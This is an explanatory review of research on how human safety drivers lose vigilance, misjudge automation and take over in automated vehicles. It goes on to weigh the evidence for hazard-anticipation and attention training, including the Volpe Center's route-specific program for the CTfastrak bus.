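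The hit rate stayed above 90 per cent, but the miss rate rose nearly fivefold, from about 1.3 per cent to about 6.2 per cent. The number of unhandled failures depends on the miss rate, so on these figures the automation would have to fail about a fifth as often late in the drive for the vehicle and driver together to be as safe as at the start.

Mishler and Chen also tried to prevent the decline by interrupting some participants eight times with recorded yes-or-no questions. One group heard general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year, and another heard questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles an hour. The general-knowledge group caught 98.0 per cent of the hazards over the whole drive, compared with 94.5 per cent for both the road-question group and the group with no questions. Responses slowed in all three groups.

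Mishler and Chen suggest that the road questions cancelled their own benefit by making people search the scene, which used the same visual attention as the main task. A simpler possibility is that the questions drew people's eyes to signs and objects on the right, while the dangerous cars came from the oncoming lane. The result therefore doesn't rule out having safety drivers name hazards aloud, since that would direct their eyes towards the hazards. It does support brief, occasional conversation. In a 1985 experiment by Drory, a short voice exchange every 15 minutes improved people's performance on a long simulated truck drive. Continuous tasks that load memory have tended to make monitoring worse.

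### Sleepiness and wandering eyes

Other experiments measured how alert drivers were, without counting missed hazards. Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people complete two one-hour simulator drives, one driving by hand and one monitoring automation. Electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brain activity, and a camera measured how much of the time their eyes were closed. Signs of fatigue grew over both drives and were stronger throughout the automated one. The changes appeared in the EEG before they appeared in the participants' behaviour.

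*The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 80 per cent of participants showed signs of sleepiness after 50 minutes of automated driving with nothing else to do. Almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Participants were less fatigued when they drove by hand or worked on a memory task during automated driving. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021) concludes that people who supervise show sleepiness that manual driving would have hidden. A safety driver who slept badly may therefore feel alert on the drive to the depot but struggle to stay awake an hour into the shift.

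People's beliefs about their job also seem to matter. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) gave 23 people three 17-minute rides in a prototype based on a Volkswagen Golf. The car went round a two-kilometre loop on a test track in Stuttgart at up to 50 km/h. Participants drove one ride themselves. In the Level 2 ride, they had to supervise constantly and step in if the automation failed. In the Level 3 ride, the researchers told them that the car would alert them in advance if it needed help.

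Mental workload was lower during the Level 3 ride than during the Level 2 ride or manual driving. Participants were also sleepier during the Level 3 ride than during manual driving, by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. EEG recordings were consistent with these results. The Level 2 ride did not differ reliably from manual driving, though with 23 people and 17 minutes, Figalová and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. They did not test hazard detection.

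Like participants in the Level 2 ride, a safety driver on a Level 4 bus is told to supervise, but the automation is at least as capable as in the Level 3 ride. The Stuttgart result suggests that a clear duty to supervise may keep people more alert, at least for a quarter of an hour. It does not show whether the instruction still works after weeks in which the bus has needed no help.

Drivers who stay awake may still pay attention to things other than the driving. In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) had 27 volunteers drive a simulated highway for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with automation. The volunteers were told to stay attentive to the driving. Each drive passed ten billboards with well-known logos, and afterwards the volunteers took a surprise memory test. They were more likely to have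 looked at, and to recognise, the billboards they passed while the automation was driving.

A display inside the vehicle can also draw attention away from the road. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, recorded the eye movements of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The participants had no side task, and a tablet showed the speed limit, coming events such as roadworks, and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings. They concentrated on the road when driving manually but looked at the tablet for long periods when the car was driving itself. This adds to the concern that a screen of sensor data may distract safety drivers.

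### Experiments that found no decline

McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 studies of vigilance in partially automated driving. Most found some sign of a decline, but several measures stayed level. In one simulator experiment, drivers were no slower to report red cars at the end of 40 minutes. In another, drivers watched for a particular billboard, and their responses slowed slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Responses also did not slow consistently in tasks where drivers heard two kinds of tone and responded to only one.

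One explanation is that the test itself kept people alert. A driver who hears a tone every few seconds is no longer doing the dull job the researchers wanted to study, and frequent emergencies can have the same effect. With too few emergencies, however, the results are too noisy to show a difference. An experiment with 30 drivers and only two emergencies per drive found no reliable difference between manual and automated driving, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

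Nine of the 20 papers in the review include an experiment with a single critical event per drive. A single event is closer to what a safety driver faces than repeated hazards are, and it can show that people respond more slowly under automation than when driving manually, as they did when a parked van pulled out in front of them. Researchers need repeated hazards to track a decline within one person's drive, but repetition leads the driver to expect more hazards.

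The decline in vigilance also depends on the kind of hazard. In 2014 Szalma and colleagues found no decline when observers moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and argued that the decrement comes partly from artificial laboratory displays. Greenlee's participants also moved through a three-dimensional scene, and their performance did decline, but they had a third of a second to judge whether a grey car in fog protruded by 38 centimetres, which is a laboratory discrimination task in a road setting. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found little overlap between the experimental tasks and the classic vigilance decrement. A figure such as 30 per cent fewer detections is therefore a poor estimate for a safety driver who has several seconds to see a barrel in the lane, though it is more relevant to spotting a person half hidden beside a pillar.

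In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had participants work on a visual task for varying lengths of time, then look up at a road scene and press a button if they saw a hazard. The time spent looking away made no difference to how often or how fast participants detected imminent hazards. Glaser and colleagues suggest that an imminent hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically.

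This doesn't make long glances safe, because a driver doesn't see the road until the glance ends. It also doesn't apply to latent hazards. A truck stopped in the lane may draw the eyes of a driver who has just looked up, but a concrete pillar with nobody visible beside it will not.

### Eyes on the threat

A driver can see a hazard and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on the AstaZero test track in Sweden with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on developing automation. They sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed the road and kept its distance from a car in front, mostly at 70 km/h. The automation worked almost perfectly for about half an hour. The researchers told everyone to supervise at all times and said they could steer or brake whenever they wished.

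After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to avoid an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable model of a stationary car or a full rubbish bag. Participants could glimpse the obstacle on a bend about 14 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it. When that car swerved, participants had about three seconds before reaching the obstacle.

In the first experiment the test car braked by itself. In the other two it did not, and the 76 participants had to avoid the object themselves. The researchers gave them a good deal of help:

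- In the second experiment, participants read detailed instructions on their duty to intervene. The car warned them if they looked away too much, and halfway through it drifted out of its lane, which showed that it could fail.
- In the third, participants had classroom training about a week earlier. It explained the car's limitations and used videos to show what they should do in risky situations. Some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

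The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 participants (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent.

Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch, meaning that the driver sees the threat but expects the car to deal with it. To respond in time, a driver has to notice the object, recognise that it is in the way and predict that the car won't avoid it. These drivers got the prediction wrong after half an hour of smooth driving had given them good reason to trust the car. A car that is about to brake looks the same as one that isn't until braking should begin, so a driver who waits to be sure has little time left to respond.

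In Endsley's model of situation awareness, the drivers' mistake was an error in projection, because someone supervising an automated vehicle has to forecast what it will do as well as what other road users will do. A gaze-tracking camera would have recorded these drivers as attentive, since it can't detect a mistaken forecast.

The 28 per cent figure calls for caution. The researchers told participants that the purpose was to evaluate their experience of "autonomous driving", which may have encouraged them to leave the driving to the car. Volvo employees may also have trusted a Volvo more than other people would. A second member of the research team sat in the car as a backup safety driver, so participants had someone else to rely on. Some may have thought a rubbish bag not worth swerving for, but that would not explain crashes into the model car. Because nobody faced the same situation while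 driving manually, the experiments do not show how many of the crashes automation caused.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares the two kinds of driving in a simulator. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later under automation than in manual driving, with less time left before a collision. Most of them acted early when they drove by hand. The evidence for a difference in how soon they first looked at a pedestrian was much weaker, and according to the paper, one isolated result of this kind may be a fluke. The delay in manoeuvring seems to have come mostly after the driver had seen the hazard.

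A safety driver has a harder version of the same problem, because a Level 4 bus usually does brake for the object ahead. Developers learn little about the bus if the driver takes over every time something appears in the lane, but waiting to see what the bus will do uses up the time needed for a safe takeover. The driver can avoid this by deciding beforehand at what point the bus should have begun to slow, and braking if it hasn't. Otherwise the driver has to decide in the last three seconds whether to trust the bus.

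### How long a takeover needs

Most takeover experiments begin with a takeover request, which is a sound, message or vibration that signals the driver to resume control. Researchers then measure "takeover time", which can mean the time until the driver touches the controls, understands the traffic again, or steers and brakes as well as usual.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over control. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or busy with a visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Requests that used sound or vibration also brought faster responses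 than a purely visual request or no request.

Drivers take over faster when they have less time, so a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. A driver who has two seconds must respond within two seconds or crash, so a short average may only reflect how little time the researchers allowed. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. An operator who plans for the average driver will leave too little time for slower drivers, and the shortfall will be largest in conditions where takeovers are already slow.

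Drivers take longer to understand the road than to take back the wheel. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control from an automated driving suite*, handed control back to drivers at different times before a latent hazard and tracked where they looked. Drivers needed about eight seconds before they anticipated such hazards as well as people who had been driving by hand throughout. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds may therefore drive for another five without knowing where a pedestrian could step out.

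Drivers can take longer still to regain smooth control. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed back control. A little weaving may be harmless on an open motorway, but it might do harm on a narrow busway or beside a platform full of people.

These times come mainly from drivers who were free to look away or whom the experimenters distracted. A safety driver who has been watching the road should already know where the other vehicles are, and should need much less than eight seconds to understand the scene. Their hands and feet may also be close to the controls. If the job were only to respond to requests, an attentive safety driver would probably do it better than most participants in these experiments.

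### Failures without a warning

The safety driver may get no request to take over. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for a failure with no explicit alert from the vehicle. This can happen when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit it cannot recognise, or misclassifies or overlooks something in the road, and in each case the fault that makes the vehicle unsafe also prevents the warning.

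A takeover request makes the driver's task much easier because it signals that something is wrong, that the vehicle won't deal with it, and that the driver must act now. In a silent failure, the driver has to work all of this out from the road and the vehicle's movement. The driver therefore needs time to notice the problem and doubt the automation, as well as time to move a foot or turn the wheel. The Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the object, and many of them would presumably have braked if a loud alarm had sounded and the word "brake" had appeared on the dashboard.

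The real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) draw on two crashes in which the driver relied too much on the automation and the car gave no warning. There has been less research on other failures that come without warning. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) reports a lack of basic data on how drivers react when partial automation fails in a bend or brakes for no reason (phantom braking). Phantom braking is particularly dangerous on a bus because standing passengers may fall before the driver has time to press the accelerator.

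Drivers seem to respond faster when they still do part of the driving. One experiment that McWilliams and Ward reviewed compared Level 2 automation with a Level 1 system that only helped with steering. Drivers reacted to critical events faster at Level 1. This matches the laboratory finding that people recover worse from failures as automation does more of the task, but there is no obvious way to apply it to a bus that drives itself entirely.

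Some arithmetic shows how much a silent failure costs a bus driver. Suppose a bus is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and the driver needs one second to reach the brake. Suppose also that gentle braking, which standing passengers can tolerate, slows the bus by 1.5 metres per second every second, and hard braking slows it by 5. The distance needed to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*,

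where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration.

| | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total | Time away at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle stop | 14 m | 64 m | 78 m | 5.6 seconds |
| Hard stop | 14 m | 19 m | 33 m | 2.4 seconds |

To stop gently, the driver has to decide to brake while the hazard is at least 5.6 seconds away. If the hazard comes into view at seven seconds, the driver has at most 1.4 seconds to see whether the bus will slow by itself. At three seconds, the warning time in the Volvo experiment, it is too late to stop gently, and if the driver hesitates for a second, it is too late to stop even by braking hard.

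These figures are for a driver who already suspects the bus may not stop, such as one who has been watching the pillar with a foot over the brake.

### Real danger, long experience and rare failures

In Mishler and Chen's video drive, a dangerous car appeared about every 40 seconds. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partially automated vehicle on the road, which found that the driver had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is once every five to eight hours, or roughly once a shift. Drivers of a more mature system would have to intervene even less often. Researchers cannot realistically keep volunteers in a simulator for a month to observe one failure, but making failures more frequent also teaches participants to expect them.

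This limits what a company can learn from staging failures for its own drivers. If a driver handles 30 staged failures without a miss, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent, because a driver who misses one failure in ten would have about a 4 per cent chance of handling all 30. That figure applies to a driver who knows a test is under way. The miss rate could be much higher in ordinary service, after months without a failure.

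Participants in experiments are also new to the automation. They may not trust it yet, or may trust it too easily because they have never seen it fail. A safety driver who has spent months on one route learns where the bus tends to hesitate and which objects its sensors confuse. That knowledge should make some failures easier to predict. But thousands of uneventful trips may also lead the driver to trust the bus too much. In the Volvo experiment, half an hour of good performance by the automation misled more than a quarter of the drivers who had to avoid the object themselves. Experiments with a single session can't show which effect is stronger.

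A simulator also doesn't put anyone in danger, and fear of a real collision might keep a safety driver more alert than a student earning course credit. On the other hand, Greenlee's team took away participants' phones and watches in the experiment with 60 drivers, and the participants knew they were in a study. A safety driver alone on a late shift may have a phone within reach and nobody watching. Test tracks add a real vehicle and motion, but the obstacle is still a balloon or a bag, because researchers cannot ethically let a pedestrian step out in front of a bus that may not stop.

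## Trials of hazard and attention training

Training can change where drivers look, but the evidence that it prevents crashes is weak, and little of it concerns people who supervise automation. Most trials have involved teenagers who had just learned to drive, because they often crash after failing to look. An analysis of police reports on drivers aged 16 to 19 traced 43.6 per cent of crashes to poor visual scanning and 23 per cent to lapses of attention (cited in Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*). The Volpe Center based its training for bus safety drivers on programs for new teenage drivers.

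### Error training and RAPT

In error training, people make mistakes before anyone teaches them the right answer. The Volpe Center's version has three steps, which it calls mistakes, mentoring and mastery. The trainee first responds to a road scene without help and often gets it wrong. The program then explains why the answer was right or wrong, and the trainee tries the same scene again until they master it. The mistake shows trainees that they have something to learn, which a lecture may not do for someone who has driven for 20 years.

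The best-known program is Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), which teaches hazard anticipation. Donald Fisher's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed it, and Fisher later helped write the Volpe Center's bus training. In the original version, trainees viewed a road from above. They dragged yellow ovals onto places that might hide a threat, such as the area in front of a parked truck, and red circles onto the spots where the threat would emerge. In a later version, trainees viewed photographs taken every few seconds from the driver's seat and clicked wherever they would look while driving.

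Drivers trained with RAPT looked at hazards more often when they drove. In one simulator experiment, trained drivers looked at the critical part of the scene 77.4 per cent of the time and untrained drivers 40 per cent. On real roads, with a researcher in the car, the figures were 64.4 and 37.3 per cent, so even trained drivers failed to look at the hazard more than a third of the time. The benefit was still present a week later and extended to situations unlike those in the training.

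Other programs have had similar results. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes a 2015 review in which McDonald and colleagues examined 19 studies of hazard training for drivers under 21. Hazard perception improved in all 19, but none measured crashes. NHTSA gives this kind of training two stars out of five for effectiveness.

### Does hazard training prevent crashes?

Thomas and colleagues ran the largest completed test of RAPT's effect on crashes. They recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at six California licensing offices, just after the drivers had passed their road test. Office staff gave RAPT to all participants one week and only a pre-test to all participants the next. Assignment was not strictly random, but the two groups were closely matched in age, sex and pre-test scores.

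The training took about eight minutes and covered nine scenes. Trainees found the hazard in two of the nine scenes on average before the training and in nearly seven afterwards. Thomas and colleagues then followed the crash records of both groups for a year.

Trained drivers had 8.2 crashes per 100 drivers and the comparison group had 8.9, a gap that chance could easily explain. The results differed by sex and age:

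| Crashes per 100 drivers in the first year | Comparison | RAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Male, 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Male, 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Male, 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Female, 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Female, 17 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Female, 18 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Overall, trained males had 23.7 per cent fewer crashes than untrained males. This difference was statistically significant, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 42 per cent. Trained females had 10.7 per cent more crashes than untrained females, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 16 per cent fewer to 46 per cent more, so the training may have had no effect on them.

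There are reasons to doubt the result for males. Thomas and colleagues had planned from the start to compare the sexes, but they tried five statistical models and concentrated on one partly because it showed a significant difference between males and females. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The training had no detectable effect on how long drivers went before their first crash. Drivers who scored better on the RAPT tests, or improved more, did not crash less often. If the training works by teaching people to spot hazards, those who learned most should have benefited most, unless the tests measure learning poorly. Thomas and colleagues think this may well be the case, and say they do not know how the training would have reduced crashes among males.

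The Federal Transit Administration report chose error training partly on the grounds that randomised trials had shown it to reduce crashes, and it cites the California trial as evidence. In *Case studies*, a set of slides on spreading such training, Fisher and Ehsani give a 32 per cent reduction for 18-year-old males. They also answer "yes" to whether the training reduces crashes for every delivery method they rate. The California trial does not support a claim that broad. RAPT may have helped some young men, but trained 16-year-old males crashed more often than untrained ones, so picking out the age group with a good result makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

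*Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024), a British trial, compared learner drivers who were randomly offered a hazard perception course with learners who were not. In their first year after passing the test, the two groups reported 0.041 and 0.045 collisions per 1,000 miles respectively, which was not a reliable difference. But the course was voluntary, and only 3 to 16 per cent of people took up the various kinds of training and support in the trial. The result therefore shows that offering a course may achieve little, but not whether completing one reduces collisions. A bus operator can avoid low take-up by making the training compulsory.

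Some evidence suggests that training changes everyday driving. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) describes a trial with 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to hazard perception training and tested everyone before and after. The trained group's average score rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and they retained the skill in a test 65 days later. A smartphone app also recorded 17 fewer distraction events per 100 miles among trained learners than in the control group. Both groups knew that the app was recording them.

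Larger trials may show more clearly whether training affects crash rates. NHTSA has proposed a trial of RAPT in two states that would retest drivers after six months and compare their crash records. Another trial, listed by Syfrah, began in July 2024. It aims to enrol 8,000 people and compare the crash rates of those who receive hazard or attention training with those of a control group.

Even a clear result for teenagers would not show whether training helps safety drivers. Experienced bus drivers have less to learn than new drivers about where hazards appear. A safety driver's main difficulty is to keep looking for hazards, and to act on them, while the bus drives itself.

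### Glance training and the two-second limit

FOCAL, short for focused attention training, teaches drivers to look away from the road only briefly. A later version, FOCAL+, adds practice in a driving simulator. Fisher and Ehsani report that in a 2022 trial by Epstein and colleagues, FOCAL+ reduced crashes and near crashes by 41 per cent and long glances away from the road during hard-braking events by 23 per cent. This is more encouraging than the RAPT result, but the participants were teenagers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who may have had more to gain than professional drivers.

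Programs like FOCAL usually set the limit for a glance at two seconds. The figure comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded their drivers for about a year. In 2006 Klauer and colleagues compared the moments around crashes and near crashes with samples of ordinary driving. The risk of a crash or near crash was about twice as high when drivers had looked away from the road for a total of more than two seconds in a six-second period. Shorter times away did not reliably increase the risk.

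Klauer and colleagues measured the total time drivers looked away from the road, whereas the Volpe Center's rule applies to each glance separately. A driver who looks down for 1.5 seconds, up for half a second and down again for 1.5 seconds complies with the rule but spends three of those 3.5 seconds looking away. Trainers could address this by also setting a minimum time for looking back at the road.

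The drivers in the 100-Car study were also steering for themselves. In an automated bus, the system keeps steering while the driver looks away, so a two-second glance may be safer as long as the system works. If it fails without warning during the glance, a bus at 50 km/h can travel 28 metres before the driver looks back, which may leave too little room for a gentle stop. The ban on glances near a latent hazard guards against this.

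Some programs, like the Volpe Center's, teach several skills together. NHTSA describes a small trial of another, SAFE-T. Trained drivers were more likely than a placebo group to anticipate hazards and to keep their glances under two seconds, and they responded to hazards faster and more effectively. A third program, ACCEL, covers six skills, and teenagers who took it improved in all but tactical hazard mitigation. This is roughly the response a driver makes when the hazard is close, and it is the skill a safety driver needs most if the automation has failed.

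### The four CTfastrak scenarios

To apply error training to a bus route, the Volpe Center's researchers rode the CTfastrak busway with staff from the Connecticut transport department and other project partners, who pointed out places that could cause trouble. The researchers filmed the ride through the front window with a 360-degree camera. They chose ten candidate locations and developed four of them into training scenarios.

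| Location | Where the driver should look | What the driver should prepare to control |
|---|---|---|
| Signalised intersection behind a long wall | The area beside the edge of the wall, where cross traffic will appear | Speed |
| Crosswalk with a concrete pillar | The area beside the pillar, where a pedestrian could emerge | Speed |
| Dark underpass on a sunny day | The shaded roadway and shoulder | Speed, and possibly steering |
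| Station where people run across the busway | The person on the platform, and whether they are moving towards the road | Speed |

Private cars may not drive along the busway, so the hazards come from people and vehicles crossing it. At the intersection, the transport department planned to install sensors that would alert the bus to approaching cross traffic. The training still taught drivers to be ready to control the speed there, because bad weather could obscure the sensors or the bus might not receive the signal timings.

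The researchers built the training in Microsoft PowerPoint, with Visual Basic code that let the slides respond to mouse clicks. Each location appears in three modules, which teach anticipation, mitigation and attention, in that order. The researchers regard attention as the foundation of the other two skills, but they put it last because its module uses video, which trainees find easier to follow after studying still pictures of the same places.

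### The pillar in all three modules

In the anticipation module, the trainee sees a still picture of the crosswalk from the driver's seat and has to click on the place to watch. The correct area is an invisible oval beside the pillar. A trainee who clicks anywhere else, such as on the crosswalk markings, gets a second try. After two wrong answers, the program reveals the correct place and the trainee clicks once more. The program then explains that the pillar could hide a pedestrian who is about to cross.

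The mitigation module shows the same crosswalk again, with a reminder of where the hazard is. The trainee then chooses steering, speed or continued monitoring. A trainee who chooses only to keep monitoring learns that this is wrong and that the driver should be ready to slow the bus in case a pedestrian emerges, and can then choose again.

In the attention module, the trainee watches a video of the bus approaching the crosswalk. A button marked "view mirror" replaces the road with a picture of cars divided into 12 numbered boxes, and the trainee has to find every box that contains any part of a red car. Another button brings back the road. The video keeps running while the picture is on screen, so the trainee misses that part of the approach.

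The clip lasts 30 to 60 seconds, and at the end the trainee reports the numbers of the boxes. The program then shows whether any look at the cars lasted more than two seconds or came when the trainee should have been watching the pillar. Either counts as a failure, however many red cars the trainee found. The trainee then gets an explanation of how to divide attention safely and tries again.

This last exercise makes trainees feel the conflict between finishing a task and watching the road. A good strategy is to count a few cars early, look back at the road well before the pillar and count the rest after the bus has passed it. A safety driver could use the same strategy when reading a screen or checking a mirror.

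### The trial with fourteen federal employees

The researchers had hoped to test the training on 20 bus operators, but none were available, so they recruited 14 federal employees at the Volpe Center, all with driving licences. The ten women and four men were 35 years old on average, with nearly 18 years of driving experience.

Seven people received the hazard and attention training. The other seven received similar placebo training, with three modules on the driver-assistance features of a 2018 Cadillac, each followed by a quiz with feedback. Everyone took the same test before and after training. It covered the four locations in all three modules and allowed one attempt at each item, with no feedback. The researchers used an eye tracker to see where participants looked and clicked on the screen.

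Each person gave 12 scored answers, so each group gave 84. The trained group improved from 35 correct answers (41.7 per cent) to 79 (94 per cent), and the placebo group from 41 (48.8 per cent) to 42 (50 per cent).

| Module | Change with hazard and attention training | Change with placebo training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard anticipation | +39 points (11 more correct out of 28) | −4 points (1 fewer) |
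| Hazard mitigation | +29 points (8 more) | +4 points (1 more) |
| Attention maintenance | +89 points (25 more) | +4 points (1 more) |
| All three | +52 points (44 more out of 84) | +1 point (1 more) |

Every trained participant finished with a higher score than every participant in the placebo group. If the training had made no difference, a complete split between two groups of seven would happen by chance about once in 1,700 trials. The small sample is therefore no reason to doubt that the training raised scores on this test. It is harder to tell whether the higher scores mean that people became better at the job.

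The scores for mitigation may mean very little. Pressing the brake on the Connecticut buses switches off the automation, so the researchers counted controlling the speed as correct at every location. They told trainees this at the end of the module, before the final test. A trainee could then score full marks by choosing speed each time without looking at the picture. The test would be more informative if it included places where the driver should steer round an obstacle, or where the driver doesn't need to prepare to take over.

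More than half of the overall gain came from the attention module. A rise of 25 correct answers out of 28 means that the trained group got at most three right beforehand. The instructions told participants to monitor the road safely while they counted cars, but the two-second limit apparently came up only in the feedback during training, which the placebo group never received. The improvement may therefore show mainly that people can follow a rule once they have heard it. That is useful, since drivers need to know the rule, but it does not show that they will keep to it when they are bored and have a phone with them.

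The final test in the anticipation module used the same pictures as the training, so trainees may have remembered where to click. Thomas and colleagues say their own RAPT test may have had this problem and measured "short-term spatial recognition memory" instead of learning. They also note that experienced drivers often do no better than beginners on click tests, although eye tracking on the road shows that experienced drivers are better at recognising hazards. A bus operator might therefore do badly on the pictures at first and improve with training, without getting better at spotting hazards from the bus.

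Remembering the right place is less of a flaw for someone driving a fixed route than for a teenager who will drive all over California. The training is partly meant to help safety drivers remember the pillar. The trial does not show whether someone who has learned to click beside the pillar will also look there at the right moment from a moving bus, on the hundredth trip.

No one in the trial drove or monitored automation. The longest continuous task was a one-minute video in which a hazard was certain to appear, so the trial could not reveal a vigilance decrement. The training also did not include the several hundred repetitions that made detection automatic for Fisk and Schneider's participants. An operator could easily provide that much practice by repeating the exercise over several weeks, but would first have to find out whether the practice helps on the road.

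The training also does not teach drivers when to stop relying on the automation and act, a decision that the Volvo drivers on the test track got wrong. A fourth module could show a pedestrian stepping into the road and have trainees mark the point by which the bus should have begun to slow.

### The case for cheap, route-specific training

The Federal Transit Administration report calls the results preliminary and says a trial with bus operators is critical, since operators are highly trained and may already spot latent hazards better than other drivers. It also acknowledges that earlier evidence for the method came from new drivers in ordinary vehicles. The researchers expected the benefits to carry over to professionals and to the different task of monitoring, but had not tested this. They note in support that bus operators using automation have the same problems with situation awareness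 as car drivers.

The Federal Transit Administration summary of the study goes a little further, arguing that because the training worked about equally well at all four locations, it should also work on other routes. But the researchers tested people only at the locations covered in their training, so the trial does not show that the training helps at places they had not studied. The gains also varied, from nine extra correct answers out of 21 at the underpass to 14 at the station, although with so few answers the difference may be due to chance. The results do make it plausible that another agency could teach its own drivers about its own hazards.

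The strongest argument for the method is its low cost, since an agency needs a laptop, common software and film of its own route. Most of the work requires only a basic knowledge of PowerPoint, although someone has to adapt the code. The Federal Transit Administration offers a guide for trainers. Each hazardous location needs three exercises, so a route with ten would need 30. Pictures of their own route make the training more credible to drivers, because they can see that they will meet these hazards.

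The training is cheap and unlikely to do much harm, so an operator could reasonably use it before the evidence is complete. However, managers may rely on it too much. A driver who scores 94 per cent on a laptop may still fall asleep an hour into a shift, and a certificate in attention maintenance does not justify a longer one. Drivers who have learned ten hazard locations may also pay less attention between them. Including some unexpected hazards in the training, such as a barrel in an otherwise empty stretch of lane, would remind trainees that the list is incomplete.

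NHTSA's *Factors That Influence Effectiveness of Hazard Anticipation and Attention Maintenance Training* (2025) describes a planned trial that is a better test of this kind of training, though again with beginners. The 168 participants will be 18 or 19 years old and will not yet have a full licence. Half will receive hazard and attention training on a screen, and half will study a driver's manual. After a 15-minute break, everyone will drive a simulator for 90 minutes while an eye tracker records whether they look towards 36 clues to hazards and how long they look away during 18 other tasks. Fisher and Jared Young, who worked together on the bus study, are advising on the statistics.

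That design would show whether learning to click in the right place also teaches people to look there while driving. The researchers will also examine whether the training's effect depends on personality. In an earlier study of drivers aged 18 to 24, such training helped those with lower scores for sensation seeking and aggressiveness but not those with high scores. If the same is true of safety drivers, an operator could not rely on training to make up for hiring someone with high scores.

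Researchers could test whether the Volpe Center's program works for its intended users by having bus operators monitor an automated bus in a simulator for a couple of hours, with few hazards and an occasional silent failure. Half of the operators would have taken the training some weeks before. The researchers would record where the operators looked and whether they braked in time.

### Training people to supervise automation

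Safety drivers need to know what the automation cannot do, as well as the road hazards that hazard training covers. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of teaching this to 36 middle-aged and older drivers. None had used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, or lane keeping assist, which helps with steering. Twelve drivers read extracts from owners' manuals. Another 12 used a tablet to read a short illustrated summary that emphasised the systems' limits. The other 12 practised in a simulator with eight situations that the systems may not handle, such as a stationary vehicle, faded lane markings or a lane closed off with traffic cones.

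All three groups knew more after training. On multiple-choice questions, the manual group's scores rose by 49 percentage points immediately after training and were still 46 points above their starting level up to a week later. The tablet group at first gained 18 points more than the manual group, but this advantage was no longer statistically reliable at the later test. The simulator group did no better than the others on the quiz, and on true-or-false questions it at first gained less than the manual group. Simulator practice may have taught skills that a written quiz cannot measure, but the experiment did not test for them.

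In the later session, participants drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on highways. The tablet group switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of safer use, but it could equally mean that the summary made people more willing to use the automation, or that they turned it off and on more often. The researchers did not measure whether participants noticed hazards or took over in time. The trial therefore shows that training improved knowledge and changed use, but not that it improved supervision.

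Knowing an automated system's limits is often not enough to change how people drive. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study that compared manuals with multimedia training and found small gains in knowledge but almost no change in driving. Some of the Volvo drivers crashed despite classroom training on the car's limitations. Training that stressed what the automation could do made people overconfident in a 2024 study by Singer and colleagues, even though the information was accurate. A supplier that trains safety drivers on its own bus should therefore spend at least as much time on where the bus fails as on what it does well.

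In a 2015 study of adaptive cruise control, Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers also gradually forgot system limitations they had not encountered on the road. This is a particular problem for safety drivers, because the failures that matter most are rare. A driver might learn in training that the bus can overlook a person in the shadow of an underpass, but stop believing it after driving through the underpass safely for six months.

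The follow-up tests in these trials took place between a week and about two months after training, but a safety driver may hold the job for years. Without results from longer trials, an operator cannot know in advance how often to repeat the training. It could find out by testing its own drivers every few months, using new pictures of the route and examples of the bus's recent mistakes.

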